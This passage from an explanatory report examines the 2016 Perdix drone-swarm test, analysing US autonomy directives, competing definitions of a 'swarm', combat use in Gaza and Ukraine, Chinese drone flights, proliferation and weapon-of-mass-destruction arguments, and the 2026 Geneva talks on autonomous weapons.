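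An armed Perdix would have been a different case. The American definitions of weapon autonomy depend mainly on a person's role in selecting targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* quotes a definition under which a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on.

The three road segments in the example could instead be three vehicles to attack. If an officer had chosen the vehicles and the drones only settled which drone would attack which vehicle, the swarm would probably count as semi-autonomous. If the drones found and chose the vehicles themselves, the 2012 directive would generally have required three senior officials to approve the weapon before formal development and again before anyone fielded it. Autonomous systems didn't need this approval for some forms of electronic attack against equipment, such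 as jamming, and CBS suggested jamming radar as one use for Perdix.

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the wording on human judgment, still excluded unarmed platforms, and added the department's ethical principles for AI. It also required a new senior review when a change to an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms took it outside what officials had approved. The engineers at China Lake had programmed a new manoeuvre within hours. Under the 2023 directive, a large enough change to an armed autonomous swarm might have needed senior review first.

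In June 2026 President Trump ordered a further revision within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should extend its definition to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The extended definition could cover the software that divides work among a swarm's drones, if that software also chose what to attack.

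Congress may define the human's role more precisely. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would require human supervision, a way to stop a weapon, and records of the data and logic used to select targets.

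## What did outside analysts make of the test?

No outside analyst appears to have seen SCO's test data. Those who commented on the flight had the Pentagon's release, the telemetry video and the CBS broadcast. Most accepted Roper's account of what the drones had done, but the commentators disagreed about what the test meant.

### Cheap drones against expensive defences

In the BBC's *US military tests swarm of mini-drones launched from jets*, Elizabeth Quintana of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thought small, cheap, disposable drones were one way to deal with air defences built to spot very large, fast aircraft. However, she expected the military to use Perdix mainly for surveillance in the near term. The BBC went further and described the drones as "able to dodge air defence systems", a claim that nothing published about the test supports.

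Kelsey Atherton argued in Popular Science that a $45,000 missile is a good way to destroy an $18 million Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, but a bad way to destroy one small drone when 102 others are flying the same mission. SCO never published a price for Perdix. Dividing Roper's figure of $20 million for the programme by the 670 drones SCO had flown gives about $30,000 each, but that includes development, so an extra drone presumably cost far less. Atherton's argument therefore probably holds as long as the defender is firing missiles.

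*Drone swarms*, a 2021 article by Maaike Verbruggen, a Brussels researcher on military technology, mentions microwave weapons, electromagnetic interference and nets as other options for a defender. The attacker also has to risk an expensive aircraft. A Perdix could fly about 25 to 37 kilometres on its battery, plus any distance it gained by gliding down, so a Super Hornet would have to come fairly close to the defences that the drones were meant to face in its place. The longer flight time that SCO planned for the seventh generation would have reduced this risk.

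Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot, thought the test mattered because it had happened at all. She told Smithsonian magazine that there was "a lot of animosity toward drones" and that she hoped the Navy's culture would change. The Navy lent three fighters and a range, but this is only modest evidence of such a change, since SCO ran the programme from outside the Navy.

Atherton called Perdix a breakthrough "for autonomy and for swarms, not for lethality". He didn't find the lack of lethality very reassuring, because he thought autonomy was the hard part and a similar drone with explosives could fly to a given point and crash there. He is right about a fixed target at a known position. But the drone would have to carry enough explosive to do damage, and Tao and Hansman had allowed their prototype a payload of 10 grams. To hit a moving target, the drone would also have to recognise it, and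 no one has reported a Perdix doing that.

### Was it a true swarm?

Verbruggen made two statements about the flight that are hard to reconcile. She wrote that more than 100 vehicles "made decisions without human help", dating this to 2017, the year of the announcement. A little later she wrote that the people behind Perdix hoped to develop a fully fledged swarm but had not yet done so, and that all the displays so far were "proto-swarms" at best.

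She says the drones in a true swarm interact, share goals and pursue them together while responding to their environment. This definition excludes light shows, such as the one at the 2018 Winter Olympics, and a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy in which people controlled several drones remotely.

Just over a year earlier, in *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) had defined a swarm more exactly, as a group whose members communicate and coordinate with one another. She called a group that attacks together without doing so a proto-swarm. She described four ways to organise a swarm. A leader can command every drone, or orders can pass down through several layers. Without a leader, the drones can agree on their tasks, for instance by voting or holding an auction, or each can respond to its neighbours.

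If Perdix drones radio one another and divide up a road, as Roper described, they belong with the swarms that agree on their tasks and are not a proto-swarm under the 2019 definition.

Verbruggen had probably raised her standard between the two statements. Her 2021 criteria include responding to the environment, and as far as anyone has shown, the drones at China Lake responded only to one another. She also complained that researchers who test swarms outdoors simplify the mission and the surroundings. Both statements could hold if each drone picked its route without human help or regard to the others, but the Pentagon had claimed collective decisions, and Verbruggen gave no reason to doubt it. She seems to have meant that Perdix was not yet a useful military swarm, which is fair, but by her earlier definition "proto-swarm" was the wrong word.

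The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2020), proposed a loose definition, under which robots form a swarm if they coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. It said separately that military swarms were not yet operational and that the technology was "rather brittle". This seems the better approach, because it allows Perdix to be called a swarm without implying that it was ready for war.

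Even analysts who define "swarm" carefully can use it inconsistently. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, Zachary Kallenborn (2020) distinguishes swarms from "drones en masse", which don't communicate with one another and follow human instructions or a preset program. Yet he cites the Olympic show, which was drones en masse by his own distinction, as an example of what a swarm can do.

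In August 2025, Bates and Quick used a much stricter definition in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*. They define a true swarm as one with no central controller or leader, whose drones keep synchronising a shared picture of the situation and decide together what to do next, even when some of them fail and the radio links falter. After interviewing at least a hundred experts, they wrote that they had seen "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere".

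Bates and Quick illustrate this with a battle between two groups of 500 drones. The Blue drones fly scripted formations under one operator, and each attacks an enemy near it. The Red drones assign themselves one target each, which saves ammunition, and they stay coordinated when the enemy jams their links to headquarters. Bates and Quick count only Red as a swarm, and they think the American defence industry is building groups like Blue.

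They don't mention Perdix, though Roper's description of it sounds much like Red. Perhaps Perdix was an exception they missed, or perhaps it would have stopped working as a swarm once its radio links failed. The published evidence doesn't settle which. Bates runs a startup that licenses the kind of software the article urges the Pentagon to buy, so she has a commercial interest in saying that nobody has it yet.

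Their definition may also be too strict. They argue that drones must continuously agree on a shared picture of the world to swarm. In the auction method that Choi and his co-authors published, the drones only have to agree on the winning bids.

### Swarms in combat

Verbruggen wrote in February 2021 that true swarms did not yet exist on the battlefield. The first serious counterexample came that May, when Israel used groups of small quadcopters over Gaza. Kallenborn, in *Swarming Drones*, calls this the first time a state used a drone swarm in combat. The Israeli company commander told the news site Walla, according to All Israel News, that his unit had flown more than 30 swarm sorties. They gathered intelligence and helped other drones to attack.

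He didn't explain how the drones coordinated. Defense Update describes the unit's drones as autonomous and says that the Israeli company Elbit Systems supplied its first swarms. But according to Times of Israel reporting that UAS Vision reprinted, each quadcopter monitored its own patch of land, and when one detected a launch, other aircraft or ground units fired. People could have assigned those patches before take-off. Drones dividing up a patch among themselves when one had to land would be better evidence of a swarm, but none of these accounts mentions that.

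The reports from Ukraine are more convincing. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes software from Swarmer, an American startup, which one Ukrainian unit had used more than 100 times. "You set the target and they do the rest," an officer from the unit said. A typical team has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. A person marks targets in the video and orders the strike, and the drones calculate when each bomber should attack based on its distance, remaining battery and supply of bombs. The operator can transmit to them only once a minute, which gives the enemy less to interfere with.

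These drones meet Verbruggen's 2019 definition because they coordinate among themselves towards a shared goal, and they do it against an enemy, but there are only three of them. Swarmer had successfully tested groups of up to 25 and was preparing a test with 100, about as many as SCO released in 2016.

Oleksandr Kamyshin, who designed Ukraine's drone programme, was more cautious. Asked in CBS News' *Drone swarms* whether the first country to use swarms effectively would have a massive advantage, he said he believed so, and that Ukraine and Russia were both close but "None got there yet". He probably meant swarms large enough to change the war. In the same report, Ronan Sefton, a US Army captain who studies the lessons of Ukraine, said that people often debate what swarm technology means. He described it as "just a lot of drones working together at one time", which would include many groups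 that Verbruggen and Bates would exclude.

So Verbruggen's claim about the battlefield is out of date for small teams, but on the public evidence it still holds for swarms the size of the one at China Lake.

### The Chinese flights

Powers (2017), in *How Intelligent Drones Are Shaping the Future of Warfare*, described the Perdix test as a step in a "swarm-drone arms race" that China had been leading with a flight of 67 drones. In June 2017 Chinese state media reported a flight of 119, which put China back in the lead by number of drones.

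The figure of 67 also casts doubt on the Navy's publicity. Alex Ordway, the test engineer, had said that the China Lake test was more than three times the scale of any other known swarm launch, but 103 is only about one and a half times 67. He may not have known about the Chinese flight, or may not have counted it as a swarm.

The numbers are a poor way to rank the two countries. The 103 is a count of drones launched, and by Roper's survival rate as many as ten may have been lost immediately, a large part of the gap between 103 and 119. The BBC also described the Chinese drones of 2016 as larger. Most importantly, a count doesn't show who assigned the drones their tasks. China also held a Guinness record for flying 3,051 drones at once, but those were pre-programmed and made no decisions of their own. Quintana told the BBC that the competition wouldn't only be about the biggest swarm "but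 also about who can out-manoeuvre who", and no published data compare Perdix with the Chinese drones on that.

### Did students create the swarm?

Kallenborn thought the Pentagon had missed the most important fact about the swarm, which was who built it. In *Meet the future weapon of mass destruction, the drone swarm* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021), he wrote that SCO "did not actually create the swarm" and that MIT engineering students did, from commercial components. He argued that if students could do it, the spread of the technology was "virtually inevitable".

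The MIT work doesn't support this. In *Development of an In-Flight-Deployable Micro-UAV*, Tao and Hansman summarise the project as a folding aircraft, a protective case and a way of surviving ejection. Their summary doesn't mention swarming, or even communication between aircraft. The students called the drone Locust, which suggests somebody had large numbers in mind, but the name doesn't show that anyone had written swarming software.

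The Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) credits the department with an "initial design" from which Lincoln Laboratory developed Perdix in 2013. It mentions the commercial components when describing its own later upgrades. Lincoln Laboratory was certainly working on swarms by then. In *A Letter from the Director*, Eric Evans (2017) listed demonstrations of drone swarms that "can self-assemble and adapt" among the laboratory's projects, though he didn't name Perdix. Most likely, students designed the aircraft, and professional engineers at the laboratory and SCO turned it into a swarm. No public source identifies who wrote the swarming software.

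Kallenborn's worry about proliferation doesn't depend on the students. He also argued that a swarm is mainly a programming problem, and that once an algorithm for dividing tasks exists, anyone can share it. Choi and his co-authors published their auction algorithm in 2009. But turning a published algorithm into a working swarm is hard. In 2020 Kallenborn himself had called making drones communicate and adapt "a significant technical challenge," especially for non-state groups.

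Irving Lachow (2017) had raised a similar concern in *The upside and downside of swarming drones*, published within months of the announcement. He accepted that swarms could save lives and expensive equipment, but he thought proliferation could be an especially serious problem with swarms and wanted governments to consider the risks before the technology matured.

### A weapon of mass destruction?

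Kallenborn argues more broadly that swarms that are both armed and fully autonomous are weapons of mass destruction, a category that excludes Perdix. His reasons are that such swarms could kill very large numbers of people and couldn't reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

Kallenborn estimated in the Bulletin article that 39,000 armed drones could do as much harm as the Nagasaki bomb. He appears to assume that every drone works and kills one person, since he adds that fewer would be enough if each could harm several people. If a tenth failed at launch, which is consistent with Roper's survival rate, an attacker would need more than 43,000. The three jets at China Lake carried about 34 drones each, so releasing 39,000 would take more than 1,100 jet loads. An attacker could launch from the ground instead, but would still have to coordinate nearly 380 times as many drones as SCO did.

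On the risk to civilians, he points out that even an error rate of 0.1 percent is serious across thousands of drones. In a swarm of 39,000, it would mean about 39 wrong targets, which is terrible but hardly indiscriminate. His stronger argument is that the errors may not be independent. Drones in a swarm act on one another's information, so a mistake by one could spread to the rest. The communication that lets a swarm recover from losses would then make it more dangerous.

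Verbruggen notes that commanders can contain some of this by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates. At China Lake, SCO's drones were confined to a test area, couldn't change their play and had a battery that lasted a little over 20 minutes. Those limits keep a malfunctioning swarm from going far, but it can still do the wrong thing inside the test area. Verbruggen reports that in a December 2020 test of the US military's Golden Horde programme, two weapons that chose their behaviour from a playbook bombed the wrong target.

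She also worried that an adversary probably couldn't tell whether a swarm was armed or only taking pictures, and might treat a surveillance flight that strayed over a border as an attack. Roper had presented much the same uncertainty as an advantage of cheap drones, because an enemy would have to prepare for the worst. But such an enemy may also shoot first, so the benefit is hard to separate from the danger.

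### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, they failed to launch negotiations on rules but agreed to keep talking for two more years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty.

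The wording changed overnight. Magnus Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a draft at about two in the morning still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the draft no longer included them. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law, considers the result close to worthless. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, also regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

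Even a binding treaty might leave out many swarms, because diplomats generally have in mind weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Perdix was unarmed, a person chooses the targets for Swarmer's drones in Ukraine, and the quadcopters over Gaza found targets for others to attack. Verbruggen argued in 2019 that policymakers should consider unarmed swarms too, because the information they gather can lead to deadly attacks. She also argued that most arms control treaties deal with individual weapons, whereas the harm from a swarm comes from how its members act together.

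Kallenborn suggested the more modest step of adding drones to the UN's register of conventional arms, with a separate entry for those capable of swarming. Governments would then learn something about who was buying what. The swarming entry would be hard to check, though, because the same aircraft can fly alone or in a swarm depending on its software.
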